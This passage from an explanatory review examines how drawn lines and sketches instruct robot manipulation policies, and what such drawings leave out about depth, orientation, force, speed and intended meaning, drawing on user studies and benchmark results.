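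The participants also tried two other drawing interfaces. In a simplified version of RT-Trajectory, they had to enter heights along the path, and several found it unclear how to do this. Sketch-to-Skill required them to draw the same path from two camera angles, and their two drawings often didn't match. Policies trained with either method did significantly worse than those trained with L2D2, and 11 of the 12 participants preferred L2D2. People's success with drawing therefore depends a good deal on what the interface asks them to draw.

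*AnyUser* includes a broader study in which 32 people drew commands on a tablet. They asked one robot to mop around a table and another to wipe part of a table without touching a cup. One group simulated being unable to speak and used only drawings, while the others could add a few words.

| Group | People | Time to give the instruction | Attempts at drawing | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
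| Aged 65 to 80 | 10 | 63 seconds | 1.5 | 90.0% |
| Drawings only | 8 | 55 seconds | 1.3 | 93.8% |
| Little technical experience | 7 | 68 seconds | 1.7 | 85.7% |
| Control group | 7 | 50 seconds | 1.2 | 96.4% |

Most people managed to draw a usable instruction in about a minute, and those without words did nearly as well as the control group. However, the groups are small, and the 96.4 percent figure is puzzling. Seven people doing two tasks each makes 14 trials, and no whole number of successes out of 14 gives that percentage.

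The study did not test any other way of giving the instruction. Saying "mop the area around the table" takes a few seconds, so a minute of drawing is worthwhile only if it improves the result, which it may not for the area around a whole table. To specify "this section" of a tabletop, however, the person has to point, draw, or describe the section's edges.

Other comparisons of interfaces have produced mixed results. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a study in which users operating a mobile robot with an arm found a web-based sketch interface less demanding and more intuitive than controlling each axis separately. The paper also warns that such studies don't establish a general ranking of interfaces.

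*Comparative Evaluation of an XR Pen-based Control Interface* (2026) compared four ways of directing a mobile robot. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, handheld motion controllers scored 77 and a standard screen interface scored 68.5. A mixed-reality pen, used with a headset, scored lower than both, in a range the researchers call "low marginal". Giving people a pen is evidently not enough to make an interface easy to use, though a pen in mid-air lacks the steady surface of a tablet.

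None of these studies fully measures how much of a person's intention a drawing conveys, because the researchers set the tasks. The participants had no wishes of their own about where the cup should go, so nobody could check whether the robot came closer to what they wanted with a drawing than with a sentence. *DeicticVLA* (2026), a policy that accepts words, marks or both, would allow such a comparison with a single robot. Its developers have not yet tested whether marks save users effort. They propose a study comparing the three kinds of instruction by completion time, instruction length, number of corrections and perceived workload.

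## What does a flat drawing leave out about depth and orientation?

A line on a camera image gives the direction of each point from the camera, but not its distance or how the gripper is turned. The robot needs this missing information to move its arm, so it has to come from another source.

### One stroke, two movements

For a pixel (u, v), the reversed pinhole formula that VIEW uses can be written as

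(x, y, z) = z · (u/f, v/f, 1)

The pixel fixes u/f and v/f, but the distance z can be any positive number. Doubling z also doubles x and y, so the point stays on the same pixel. All the points that share a pixel lie on a straight line from the camera into the scene, called a ray.

Suppose a camera is tilted down 45 degrees and has a focal length of 600 pixels. The gripper is at the centre of the image, 1 metre away. A user draws a line from the gripper straight up the image, 42 pixels long. If the gripper rises by h metres and moves away horizontally by d metres, the length of the line is

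600 · 0.707(h + d) / (1 + 0.707(d − h))

The factor 0.707 comes from the 45-degree tilt. The denominator is the new distance from the camera, which shrinks when the gripper rises and grows when it moves away.

A 42-pixel line fits a lift of about 9.3 centimetres (d = 0) and a push of about 10.6 centimetres away from the camera (h = 0) equally well, although the two movements end 14 centimetres apart. It also fits a movement of 5 centimetres up and 4.9 away, or 20 up and 12.4 back towards the camera.

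How much a drawing loses in this way depends on where the camera stands. Mehta and colleagues measure the loss as

I_loss = Var(z) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z))

where each variance describes how widely the gripper's positions spread along one of the camera's axes, and z is again the distance axis. Suppose the positions fill a box 60 centimetres wide, 40 deep and 20 high. A camera looking horizontally from the front loses 29 percent of the variance, one tilted down 45 degrees loses 18 percent, and one directly above loses 7 percent.

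Mehta and colleagues recommend the camera position with the smallest loss, which for this box is directly above. From there, however, a gripper at the centre of the image stays there when it rises. The formula weights all directions equally, although a few centimetres of height can determine whether the robot grasps an object.

### What height added to RT-Trajectory

Gu and colleagues compared the 2D version of RT-Trajectory with the 2.5D version, whose line colours also encode height, using only tasks absent from training.

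| Task | Scenes | 2D | 2.5D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place fruit in a container | 12 | 75% | 75% |
| Stand an object upright and move it | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Restock a drawer | 12 | 92% | 67% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Swivel an office chair | 10 | 0% | 70% |
| All tasks | 58 | 50% | 67% |

The 2.5D version's whole advantage comes from the two chair tasks. Across the other five, the percentages correspond to 29 successes in 40 scenes for each version. The training demonstrations took place at counters and drawers, so the policy could often infer height from the camera image in similar places. A chair seat was at an unfamiliar height, and Gu and colleagues attribute the failed picks from it to the missing height information.

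In the drawer-restocking task, however, the 2D version did better, succeeding in 11 of 12 trials compared with 8 for the 2.5D version. A difference of three trials could easily be due to chance. Small errors in the heights, which the user enters by hand, may also have caused some of the 2.5D version's failures.

The test somewhat favoured the 2.5D version because the researchers had tuned the drawings on a 2.5D policy. Drawings tuned on a 2D policy might have had different shapes. But this seems unlikely to fully explain the results for swivelling the chair, where the 2.5D version succeeded seven times and the 2D version never did.

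An upward stroke in a flat drawing can mean either lifting an object or moving it deeper into the scene. In one case, the researchers gave both versions the same path, generated by code that a language model had written. The 2.5D version lifted the object, while the 2D version moved it deeper into the scene.

Still, a flat line and a good view of the scene can work better than a complete path in space. Gu and colleagues estimated hand positions from 18 videos of people picking things up. A conventional planner that moved the gripper through those positions succeeded in 42 percent of trials, while the 2D policy, which received only the flat line from the same videos, succeeded in 94 percent. The estimated positions were rough, but the policy could adjust to the object in front of it.

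### Four missing numbers

Describing a gripper's pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. *AxisGuide* (Jang, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current policies output changes in these six numbers, plus a command to open or close the gripper. A point on a drawn line supplies two of the six, leaving out depth and all three rotation angles. More points don't help, because each has its own pose, so a line of five points supplies only 10 of the 30 numbers needed.

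A curve shows where the centre of the gripper goes. The gripper can follow the same curve with its fingers pointing down, pointing sideways or turning as it moves. Pointing the gripper along the curve doesn't always work, because a robot that moves a cup sideways has to keep the cup upright. When the wrist turns in place, as it does to turn a knob, the centre stays on one pixel, so there is no curve to draw.

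The policy therefore has to infer the angles from the scene and from similar demonstrations. RT-Trajectory did this with mixed success, standing an object upright and moving it in two of six scenes with the 2D version and three of six with the 2.5D version. The 2.5D version adds colour to show height, but not rotation. A goal sketch can show an object's orientation by its shape, though RT-Sketch still left fallen cans on their sides.

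Mehta and colleagues let the user enter the angles separately. The user selects a point on the line and sets three sliders, one for each axis of rotation, while a three-dimensional picture of the gripper turns to match. The software fills in the angles between the selected points. To teach the robot to scoop cereal, for example, the user draws a line from the spoon to the bowl, then sets the spoon's angle at the beginning and end of the scoop. This supplies all three angles, but the drawing is now only part of the instruction.

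CrayonRobo draws two of the gripper's axes as lines on the image, and a direction drawn on a flat image loses depth just as a position does. If only the directions of the lines count, each line supplies one number, so two lines leave one of the gripper's three orientation angles undetermined.

A drawn line is also ambiguous when one object hides another. Suppose a person wants the cup behind a cereal box. The box covers the cup in the image, so the line has to end on the box. That endpoint could mean a spot in front of the box, the front of the box itself or the hidden spot behind it. Likewise, a line that crosses a jar doesn't show whether the gripper should pass in front of the jar or behind it.

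*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) deals with the same confusion in a program that predicts how a scene will change as the robot moves. The program receives a rendered picture of the moving arm. The paper explains that adding the depth of the gripper and the scene helps to distinguish a gripper that is close to an object from one that only overlaps it in the image. The depth also shows which is in front. A line drawn on a single photograph cannot provide this information by itself.

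### Adding a height or a known surface

Specifying a height resolves the ambiguity because a ray usually crosses each horizontal plane only once. In the 42-pixel example, a height 9.3 centimetres above the start indicates the lift, and an unchanged height indicates the push. This works best when the camera points down. If the camera points horizontally, the ray through the centre of the image stays at one height, so knowing that height doesn't narrow down the distance.

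Specifying height is difficult for software that draws paths, as well as for users. *VLM-TDP* (2025) represents the path as voxels, which are small cubes of space, on the grounds that a line coloured to show height is harder to generate.

No one has to enter a height if the whole path lies on a known surface. In *Learning Orbitally Stable Systems for Diagrammatically Teaching* (2023), the user draws a closed shape on the image of a flat surface, and the robot learns to trace it repeatedly. The software places each point at

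s = o + r·d

where o is the camera's position, r is the direction of the ray through the drawn pixel, and d is the distance to the surface along that ray. One view is enough for this, and the method suits tasks such as wiping a table or writing on a board. It can't describe the movement that brings the cloth to the table.

### Drawing the path in two views

A second camera sees the same point along a different ray, and triangulation finds the one position in space where the two rays cross. Suppose the second camera is 1 metre to the side of the gripper, pointed at it horizontally, with the same focal length of 600 pixels. In its image, the 9.3-centimetre lift is a stroke of about 56 pixels upwards, and the 10.6-centimetre push is a stroke of about 64 pixels sideways. A user who draws in both views can therefore specify either movement.

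Hand-drawn lines rarely produce rays that cross exactly. Zhi, Zhang and Johnson-Roberson (2023), in *Instructing Robots by Sketching*, handled this by treating the drawings as rough evidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user draws the movement several times in each of two views.
2. For each view, a model estimates how likely the gripper is to be at each pixel at each moment.
3. The software follows rays through the likely pixels and keeps the places where rays from the two views come close together.
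4. It fits a range of smooth paths to those places.

Zhi and colleagues tested the result by having the user draw the same movement in a third view, which the software did not use. They projected the fitted paths into this view and measured the greatest gap between the projected and drawn curves, following both from start to finish. In three simulated scenes, the gap averaged 3.1, 3.9 and 5.3 percent of the image's width. A straight line between the correct start and end points was off by 7.4 percent in the second scene and 9.7 percent in the third.

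This test measures whether the paths agree with the user's other drawings, not whether the robot completes a task. The researchers also demonstrated five tasks on real robots, including closing a drawer with an arm mounted on a four-legged robot.

The method needs the position and angle of both cameras, which the researchers worked out from printed markers in the photographs. It also matches points on the two drawings by time, which runs from 0 to 1 in each drawing. If the gripper reaches the shelf halfway through one drawing and three-quarters of the way through the other, the software compares rays from different moments. Users find it hard to keep two drawings consistent, as the mismatched drawings in Mehta and colleagues' trial of Sketch-to-Skill showed. The result contains only positions, so the wrist angles are still missing.

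A model can draw both lines instead. *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (2025) intersects rays in much the same way, using paths a model produced in two views. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the agreement between views matters in *3DWay*. Their VLM takes a sentence and images from two cameras and marks the gripper's future positions in both images.

The robot completed 64 percent of trials on simulated tasks absent from its training when the VLM had learned to process the two images together, compared with 22 percent when it had learned to process each image separately. This shows that mismatched points can greatly reduce the success rate. The result may not carry over directly to a person who draws twice, because that person has a single movement in mind.

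Triangulation doesn't supply the wrist's angles, so Huang and colleagues had to add a rule for them. In their tests the gripper always pointed straight down, and they chose ten tasks for which that was sufficient. They also warn that the method could be less reliable if objects block a camera's view. A second camera solves the cereal-box problem only if it can see behind the box.

### Why a depth camera is not enough

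A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest visible surface, but most of a path runs through empty air, so the reading may not be the missing depth. Suppose the gripper in the 42-pixel example starts at the level of the tabletop. The pixel at the end of the line shows a patch of table 10.6 centimetres beyond the gripper. If the user meant a lift, a robot that relies on the depth reading will perform the push instead.

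Depth readings are more useful where the robot has to touch something. VIEW, the pipeline for arrows and circles, can find a grasp point from the depth at an arrow's tail because the gripper has to go to the visible object there. The route between contacts is harder to determine.

In *3D HAMSTER*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what they call the graffiti effect in HAMSTER, a system in which a VLM draws a flat path for a separate policy to follow. The policy they used works with a point cloud, a set of measured points in space, so each point on the path has to take the depth of whatever surface is behind it. The path then sticks to the surfaces in the scene as if painted on them.

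Hwang and colleagues compared these paths with paths from their own planner, 3D HAMSTER, which gives a distance for every point. They also tested the policy without any path. They measured success rates in simulation, and on a real arm they gave partial credit for completing some stages of a task.

| Test | No path | Flat path with surface depth | Path with its own depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unchanged scenes | 53.8% | 49.5% | 62.9% |
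| Simulation, average of all conditions | 36.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Real arm, pressing buttons | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| Real arm, pouring | 50% | 45% | 68% |
| Real arm, picking and placing | 30% | 46% | 62% |

In the unchanged simulated scenes and in pouring, performance was worse with a flat path than with no path. Pouring requires the robot to hold a cup at the right height above a bowl, but the surface behind that point in the image may be the bowl or the table. The flat path still helped a good deal with pressing buttons and with picking and placing, perhaps because it showed which object to go to.

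Paths with their own depth did best in every row. The flat paths came from a different planning model, however, so some of the gain may reflect how well each model interpreted the task rather than the added depth.

### Predicting the distance

If no sensor can measure the depth of a point in the air, a model can try to predict it. Hwang and colleagues tested several VLMs on 148 recordings of a robot picking up and placing objects. Gemini 3.0 Pro put both the grasp and the placement within 5 centimetres of the true positions in 16.2 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2.7 percent. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which these figures don't cover.

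Training on robot paths made a large difference, but the trained models still missed the 5-centimetre target more than half the time. RoboBrain 2.5, a VLM built for robotics, met it 39.2 percent of the time using only colour images. 3D HAMSTER's planner met it 27.7 percent of the time with colour images and about 42 percent when it also received a depth map.

Predicted distances may also have the wrong scale. *TraceGen* (2025) describes a model that predicts paths in space, and the researchers had to rescale its distances to match a depth camera. Multiplying them all by one factor often left large errors when the scene involved a lot of movement towards or away from the camera, so they calculated a separate correction for each part of the image.

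Like a depth camera's output, MolmoAct's predicted depth map covers only visible surfaces, so it doesn't give the height of a path that passes above the table. The model also skips this map when a user draws the path. The drawn points have no depth, so the model must infer from the scene how far away each one is. Lee and colleagues' description of drawn paths as unambiguous is therefore true only of the route across the image.

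Mehta and colleagues train a small network to convert each drawn pixel into one position in space. The training examples pair gripper positions, spread evenly through the workspace, with their pixels. Since many positions share a pixel, training moves the network's output towards their average. The researchers then adjust the network with a few physical demonstrations of the task, which move the output towards the heights the task uses. But each pixel still maps to a single position, so the network can't distinguish a lift from a push if both are drawn as the same line.

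### Symbols for axes and rotation

Another option is to add symbols for depth and orientation to the drawing. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, use an arrow's colour to show which spatial axis it follows. Red means forward or backward, green means left or right, and blue means up or down. A semicircular arrow shows which way to rotate the gripper.

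With this colour code, a blue 42-pixel arrow means the lift of 9.3 centimetres and a red one the push of 10.6 centimetres. Once the axis is known, only one distance fits the arrow's length. The user doesn't need to enter measurements but has to think in terms of the robot's axes, and a diagonal movement takes more than one arrow. The semicircular arrow gives the direction of a turn but not its angle.

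Zeng and colleagues designed the symbols for correcting failures rather than for assigning new tasks. People drew them on videos of robots that had gone wrong, and a VLM trained on the annotated videos learned to draw them too. When this VLM supervised a policy on a real robot, performance improved by an average of 22.2 percent. The VLM also gave written advice, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the symbols.

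AxisGuide also uses red, green and blue arrows, but the software draws them for the policy's benefit and they don't specify a task. At every step, three arrows start at the gripper and show which way it would move across the image if it moved along each of the robot's own axes. The software calculates each arrow as

Δu = Π(p + εe) − Π(p)

where p is the gripper's position, e is the direction of the axis, ε is a small step and Π is the projection onto the image. It then scales all the arrows to the same length. The calculation needs no depth camera, because the robot's joint sensors give the gripper's position.

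Jang and colleagues tested whether the arrows help a policy pick up an object from positions not used in training. With them, success rose from 52 to 66 percent in simulation and from 30 to 50 percent on a real arm. The method requires a calibrated camera but tolerates some error. When the camera's assumed position was off by 3 centimetres and its angle by 6 degrees, the simulated policy still succeeded in 63 percent of trials.

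The arrows can't restore information that a single view loses. In the 45-degree example, if the robot faces the same way as the camera, the arrows for "up" and "away" both point straight up the image. A camera in a different position would show them pointing in different directions. When the real robot had to turn a pot upright, it succeeded in 37 percent of trials with one camera and 50 percent with one camera and the arrows. With a second camera on its wrist, it succeeded in 73 percent of trials without the arrows and 93 percent with them.

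## What does a drawing leave out about force, speed and timing?

Even with exact depths and wrist angles, a drawn path does not specify how hard the robot should press, how fast it should move or when it should wait. A robot meant to polish a table could follow the path exactly and still scratch the surface by pressing too hard.

### Pressing harder on the same spot

Wiping, inserting a plug and squeezing a tube all depend on contact force. Many robots regulate it with a compliant controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring joined the gripper to a target position. To press on a table, the robot sets a target below the surface. The table stops the gripper short of the target, and the spring pushes with

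force = stiffness × depth of the target below the surface

With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a target 2 millimetres below the surface produces a force of 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, and a target 10 millimetres below produces 5 newtons.

For a camera 1 metre away with a focal length of 600 pixels, the 8 millimetres between those targets cover at most 4.8 pixels from the side and almost none from directly above. The detector in VIEW, the pipeline for arrows and circles, missed the parts of an arrow by 7 to 19 pixels on average. An error of that size in the pressing direction would change the force in this example by about 6 to 16 newtons.

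Drawing more precisely would not solve the problem, because the target lies inside the table and its pixel shows a visible part of the table instead. A robot that treats the line as a position on the surface would move the sponge there rather than press harder. The force also depends on the stiffness. At 2,000 newtons per metre, the same two targets, 2 and 10 millimetres below the surface, give 4 and 20 newtons.

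How exact the force must be depends on the task. *PhaForce* (2026) counts less than 2.5 newtons as too little for wiping and more than 25 as too much. It reports these errors separately from success because a policy can complete the wiping motion while pressing too hard or repeatedly losing contact. *KPI* (2026) reports that when a robot writes on a whiteboard, too little force loses contact and too much hinders the pen. But a method that kept the force closer to its target made little visible difference to the letters.

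In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing force control. In their system, a VLM chooses each movement and a compliant controller with a force limit carries it out. On four simulated contact tasks, the system succeeded in 95 percent of trials. With a stiff controller and no force limit, success fell to 62.5 percent and the typical peak force rose from 9.7 to 28.6 newtons. The robot still wiped successfully in 9 of 10 trials and wrote legibly in all 10, but it never inserted a peg. A good path may therefore be enough to wipe a sturdy table, but not to insert a tightly fitting part.

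### Grip strength

The circles on an RT-Trajectory drawing show where the gripper should close and open, but not how tightly it should hold. The recordings contained some information about grip strength, because when the fingers meet an object, a larger gap between their commanded and measured positions usually means a tighter squeeze. But the labelling program only checks whether there is a gap, so it draws the same green circle for an egg and a jar lid. Mehta and colleagues' drawing interface has buttons for opening and closing the gripper, and it also stores these commands as 0 or 1.

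*VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a robot hand a goal image that may be the closest thing to a drawing with forces on it. The image shows the hand holding the object, with an arrow at each fingertip whose length represents the desired force. Matching arrows on the camera image show the current force. Lee and Lim compared this with a version that received the same goal image without force arrows and the desired force as a number in the text, running 20 trials per task.

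| Task | Arrows on the goal image | Number in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Lift an egg | 70% | 40% |
| Lift a toothpaste tube | 80% | 20% |
| Insert a cup and pour from a bottle | 70% | 65% |
| Move bread with tongs | 55% | 20% |
| Stand a peg upright and insert it | 40% | 20% |

The difference for the toothpaste tube is too large to attribute to chance, but those for the egg, the pouring task and the peg could be accidental. To use the arrows well, the policy also needed a layer that Lee and Lim had added, which relates the current image to the goal image. Without it, the version with arrows succeeded in only 10, 5 and 15 percent of trials on the last three tasks, less often than the version with numbers.

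The researchers chose the forces in advance and software drew these arrows, so the user only selects the current step of the task. A person drawing them by hand would need to know both the scale and the right force. For the egg, the researchers chose 0.12 newtons per finger to make it slip, 0.4 to hold it and 1 to break it. A rough arrow could probably indicate a force between the slipping and breaking values, but few people know how many newtons an egg can withstand.

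Other systems use force arrows for different purposes. *ForceSight* (Collins, Houff and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to predict the required forces from an image and a sentence, and displayed them as arrows. When the robot ignored the predicted forces, its success rate fell from 90 to 45 percent. *Visible Touch* (2026) draws arrows on a policy's camera image to show measured contact rather than to give instructions.

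People can already specify a force on a picture for models that generate video. In *Force Prompting* (2025), the user gives a point on the image and the strength and angle of a push, and the model generates a video of the result. In *Goal Force* (2026), the user specifies the force that an object should receive, and the model generates the events leading up to it, such as a ball rolling into the object. The forces in *Goal Force* are relative to the range in each type of scene, so they don't translate directly into newtons for a robot.

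### A path without a clock

The red shading on an RT-Trajectory line shows time as a fraction of the total number of time steps, (t + 1)/T, so it doesn't show duration. Suppose a robot moves a cup 30 centimetres in 1 second, then repeats the movement in 6 seconds with the same pattern of speeding up and slowing down. The two lines have the same colours, except that the shading changes in finer steps on the slower one. But the average speeds are 30 and 5 centimetres per second, and the accelerations differ by a factor of 6² = 36, so a full cup is more likely to spill during the faster movement.

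The shading does preserve relative speed. If the robot covers the first half of the line in a fifth of the time, the red value at the midpoint is about 0.2, instead of 0.5 at constant speed. If the robot stands still for the middle half of the recording, the red value jumps from about 0.25 to 0.75 at a single point, whether the pause lasted three seconds or three minutes. Gu and colleagues describe the shading as relative, and their drawing tool has no setting for speed.

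A plain line contains even less information. Where it crosses itself, it doesn't show which branch comes first, and it can't show a pause because the gripper stays on the same pixel.

| Symbol | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowhead | Direction of movement | Speed |
| Step colour | Order of the steps | Length of each step and any wait between steps |
| Gripper circle | Where on the path to grasp or release | Grip strength |
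| Progress shading | Order and relative speed | Total duration |

Waiting for an event is harder to draw than pausing for a fixed time. If the robot should hold a cup under a tap until the cup is full, then when drawing, the user doesn't know how long that will take, and the picture shows the scene before the water runs. In Li and colleagues' system for arrows and circles, the arm moves to the next point once it is close enough to the current one. That rule depends only on the gripper's position, so the robot would leave the tap whether or not the cup was full.

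The same problem arises in ordinary grasping. Mehta and colleagues point out that a drawing doesn't show how objects respond, so a robot trained only on drawings could fail to pick up a block and still carry on to the basket. In the training data, their software moves the object along with the closed gripper, and they add a few physical demonstrations. When a person retries a failed grasp in one of these demonstrations, the robot can learn not to lift until it is holding the block.

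### Separating the route from the schedule

A drawn route can be combined with a separate schedule. *Human-robot collaborative transport personalization via Dynamic Movement Primitives and velocity scaling* (2025) writes a path as τ(s), where s is a number that increases as the robot moves along it. The velocity is then

dτ/dt = τ′(s) · ds/dt

The first factor gives the direction along the curve, which a drawing can supply once the missing depth is known. The second factor sets the pace. At each step of length Δt, the controller updates

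s(k + 1) = s(k) + σ(k)·Δt

Changing σ alters the robot's speed but not its route. With σ = 1 the robot moves at the planned speed, with σ = 0.5 it moves at half that speed, and with σ = 0 it would stop.

An interface could let the user set σ for each stretch of a line. *SketchQL Demonstration* (2024) does something similar for video search. The user draws how objects move, and each movement appears as a box on a timeline. Lengthening a box slows the movement, and shifting the boxes coordinates several objects. On a robot, such a timeline could specify durations, pauses and the coordinated movements of two arms, though it couldn't express a condition such as "until the cup is full".

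### Speed from habit or from a number

If the user doesn't specify a speed, a learned policy moves at the pace of the people who operated the robot during training. Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *TempoVLA* that each action in a typical vision-language-action model (VLA) is a small movement over a fixed time step, so the size of the movement determines the speed. A policy that learns to reproduce the size of the operators' movements therefore reproduces their pace as well.

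Jing and colleagues gave π0.5 a speed control by retiming its demonstrations. For a version at 1.5 times the original speed, their program sums three consecutive actions and splits the total into two equal ones, so three movements of 1 centimetre become two of 1.5 centimetres. The training instruction then includes a phrase such as "Perform the task at 1.5x speed."

| Requested speed | Actual speed in simulation | Successful trials |
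|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 0.52× | 95.0% |
| 1× | 1× | 96.9% |
| 1.5× | 1.37× | 97.3% |
| 2× | 1.58× | 89.4% |

The policy fell short of the highest speeds partly because it had to correct failed first attempts and partly because the arm's controller could not keep up with such large movements. On a real arm, the policy moved at 0.63, 1.29 and 1.48 times the normal speed when asked for 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times.

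Feeding in the number through an added network layer or learned tokens worked about as well as the sentence. A drawn cue might therefore work too, though Jing and colleagues did not test one. The lines in RT-Trajectory use only red and green, so hindsight labelling could put the recorded speed into the blue channel, on one scale for the whole dataset. *RePace* (2026) compares six methods for making robot policies faster, and none takes the speed from a drawing. They use clues such as the complexity of the motion, or a speed set by the user or a VLM.

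Habits are a less reliable source of force. Most VLAs receive only camera images and the robot's own state, which reveal little about contact or friction, as *ForceLDM* (2026) points out. *FD-VLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate force from these inputs, so the deployed robot needs no force sensor. Even a policy that copied the operators' force exactly might press too hard. In the demonstrations for *PhaForce*, wiping force averaged 18.7 newtons, but the researchers set a target of 12.

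### Adding words or touch

A sentence can accompany a drawing, and a few recent policies adjust their force in response to adverbs, although *TaF-VLA* (2026) describes this ability as uncommon in current VLAs. The policy in *Tabero* (2026) gripped with an average of 3.7 newtons when told to act "gently" or "softly", and 32.4 newtons for "firmly" or "tightly". The difference was much smaller for two words absent from its training. It gripped with 18.1 newtons for "forcefully" and 14.5 for "lightly", which is about four times the force it used for "gently", a word with almost the same meaning.

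The right force for an adverb also varies with the task. In *Tactile-VLA* (2025), "gently" produced 0.75 newtons on a task whose demonstrations included force words. On another task, whose demonstrations had none, "softly" produced 4.68 newtons and "hard" 9.13. The policy correctly applied more force for "hard" than for "softly", but a user could not have predicted either force.

Words work better for adjusting a force than for setting one from nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe BRIDGE, a system for robots that assist people physically, for example by scratching an itch. Each point on its planned path has a time, a position, a speed and a force. A language model turns "press harder" into a factor, normally 2 and at most 3. If the user asks for more force near the wrist, the force at distance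 d from the wrist is multiplied by

1 + (k − 1)·exp(−d²/2σ²)

where k is the factor and σ, here a distance, is 7 centimetres. With k = 2, the force doubles at the wrist, rises by 61 percent 7 centimetres away and by 14 percent at 14 centimetres.

In a study of BRIDGE with 18 older adults, participants successfully changed the robot's position, speed and force by speaking while it moved. But BRIDGE starts from a path that already includes a force. A drawn path does not, so the instruction "harder" would have no force to increase until a policy or a programmer supplied a default. Images of a path have the same limit when a robot communicates its plans to people, and *CoRI* (2025) accompanies them with written descriptions of speed and force.

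Touch and force sensors measure how hard the robot is pressing, but not how hard the person wants it to press. When Shan and colleagues hid the force readings from their VLM, success on the four contact tasks fell from 95 to 82.5 percent. When they removed the written task instructions but kept the readings and the compliant controller, success fell to 42.5 percent, and the robot failed every insertion and wiping trial. Those instructions describe the procedure as well as the contact, so the missing force information alone does not explain the drop.

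## Which different instructions can the same drawing stand for?

Suppose a user draws an arrow on the camera image from a cup, across an open laptop, to a shelf. Suppose also that the software has somehow worked out the exact position in space of every point on the arrow, so that nothing about depth is uncertain. The line passes 20 centimetres above the laptop. The user could still mean any of the following:

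- Put the cup on the shelf by whatever route is convenient.
- Carry the cup along exactly this route.
- Move the gripper, rather than the cup, along this route.
- Stay above the laptop, but otherwise take any route.
- Do this once, or do it whenever a cup appears on the counter.

People use arrows in diagrams in just as many ways. Heiser and Tversky (2006) list pointing, connecting, sequence, change over time, path and manner of movement among the relations an arrow can express. Alikhani and Stone (2018) compare arrows to verbs in *Arrows are the Verbs of Diagrams*. The comparison fits here because the verb "move" also leaves the route, the manner and the number of repetitions open, although a speaker can specify them by adding adverbs and clauses.

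### The cup's path or the gripper's

In RT-Trajectory, the line shows the path of the gripper's centre. Li and colleagues call their arrows object-centred, with the tail on the object and the head at its goal. If r is the offset from the gripper's centre to the base of the cup, the two paths are related by

cup(t) = gripper(t) + R(t)·r

where R(t) is the gripper's rotation at time t. While the wrist keeps its angle, the paths have the same shape and differ by a fixed shift. If the gripper holds the cup 8 centimetres above its base, a camera 1 metre away with a focal length of 600 pixels shows the two lines up to 48 pixels apart. A user who ends the line on the surface of the shelf probably means the base of the cup. A robot that sends its gripper there will try to push the cup 8 centimetres through the shelf.

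When the wrist turns, the paths of the gripper and the object it holds also differ in shape. For example, a robot pouring from a cup may keep its gripper almost still while the cup's rim swings through an arc.

VIEW, the pipeline that carries out Li and colleagues' drawings, mixes the two readings. The user draws the object's movement, but the software converts the points on the arrow into target poses for the gripper. The part of the cup that the gripper holds therefore follows the arrow, unless the generated code adds a correction.

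The two kinds of line also start in different places. An object's path begins at the cup, but a gripper's path includes the approach to it. If a user gave VIEW a complete gripper path, it would try to grasp something at the gripper's starting point. To push a book along the counter, the gripper has to start behind the book, so an arrow from the middle of the book can't be the gripper's path.

Newer work has not settled on reading a drawn line as the object's path. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for steering existing policies with drawn lines, which again show where the gripper should go. This may be because gripper paths are easier to label in hindsight. A robot records its gripper's position at every step, but a researcher who wants a cup's path has to track the cup through the video.

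### What it means to leave something out

A goal sketch can also be ambiguous about the objects it leaves out. Suppose the user draws the shelf with the cup on it but not the laptop. This could mean that the laptop may end up anywhere, that it should stay where it is, or that it should be removed.

Sundaresan and colleagues assume that a sketch may omit details irrelevant to the task, which excludes the third meaning, that an omitted object should be removed. Their training data support this reading because the hand-drawn sketches leave out the robot's arm. If an omission meant removal, nearly every sketch would be an instruction to remove the arm from the scene.

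The demonstrations separate the first two meanings less clearly. Operators presumably left irrelevant objects alone most of the time, so a policy that copies them will tend to do the same, even though its training objective does not specifically penalize disturbing those objects. The distinction matters if the robot knocks over an undrawn can while moving another object. The researchers' error measure would not count this, because it covers only the objects the robot was supposed to move, but a user who wanted everything else left in place would call the trial a failure.

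It is hard to draw an instruction to remove an object. The user could cross out the laptop, but the cross would break the rule that a sketch adds nothing to the finished scene. Sundaresan and colleagues list as a limitation that sketches can be ambiguous when they omit details, and suggest adding language. In this case, the words "clear the laptop away" would be enough.

### A slip or a deliberate detour

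If the line drawn for a cup's path dips by 4 centimetres just before a shelf, the user's hand may have slipped, or the user may want the cup to pass under a lamp. Most systems fix which interpretation the robot follows in advance, through how they process drawings or how they are trained.

*AnyUser*, the system that accepts sketches on a photograph, cuts each stroke into segments wherever it turns sharply or a segment gets too long. A network then assigns each segment one of seven commands, whose only turns are 45 and 90 degrees. This will usually remove a shallow wobble, along with a deliberate bend of 20 degrees. Zou and colleagues randomly shift and rescale the drawn prompts during training because people draw imprecisely. This makes their model tolerant of slips, and presumably less sensitive to small details the user intended.

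Following a line loosely helps when the line is rough. The lines that Gu and colleagues derived from videos of human hands were more squiggly than those in training. With four such videos of towel folding, the 2D version of RT-Trajectory succeeded in 75 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent for the conventional planner. Results were mixed when a language model wrote code for the path, which made it precise and straight. The policy did slightly better than the planner at picking up objects (89 against 83 percent) but worse at opening drawers (60 against 71 percent). These tests are small, but they suggest that a robot should follow a line more literally when it comes from a precise source.

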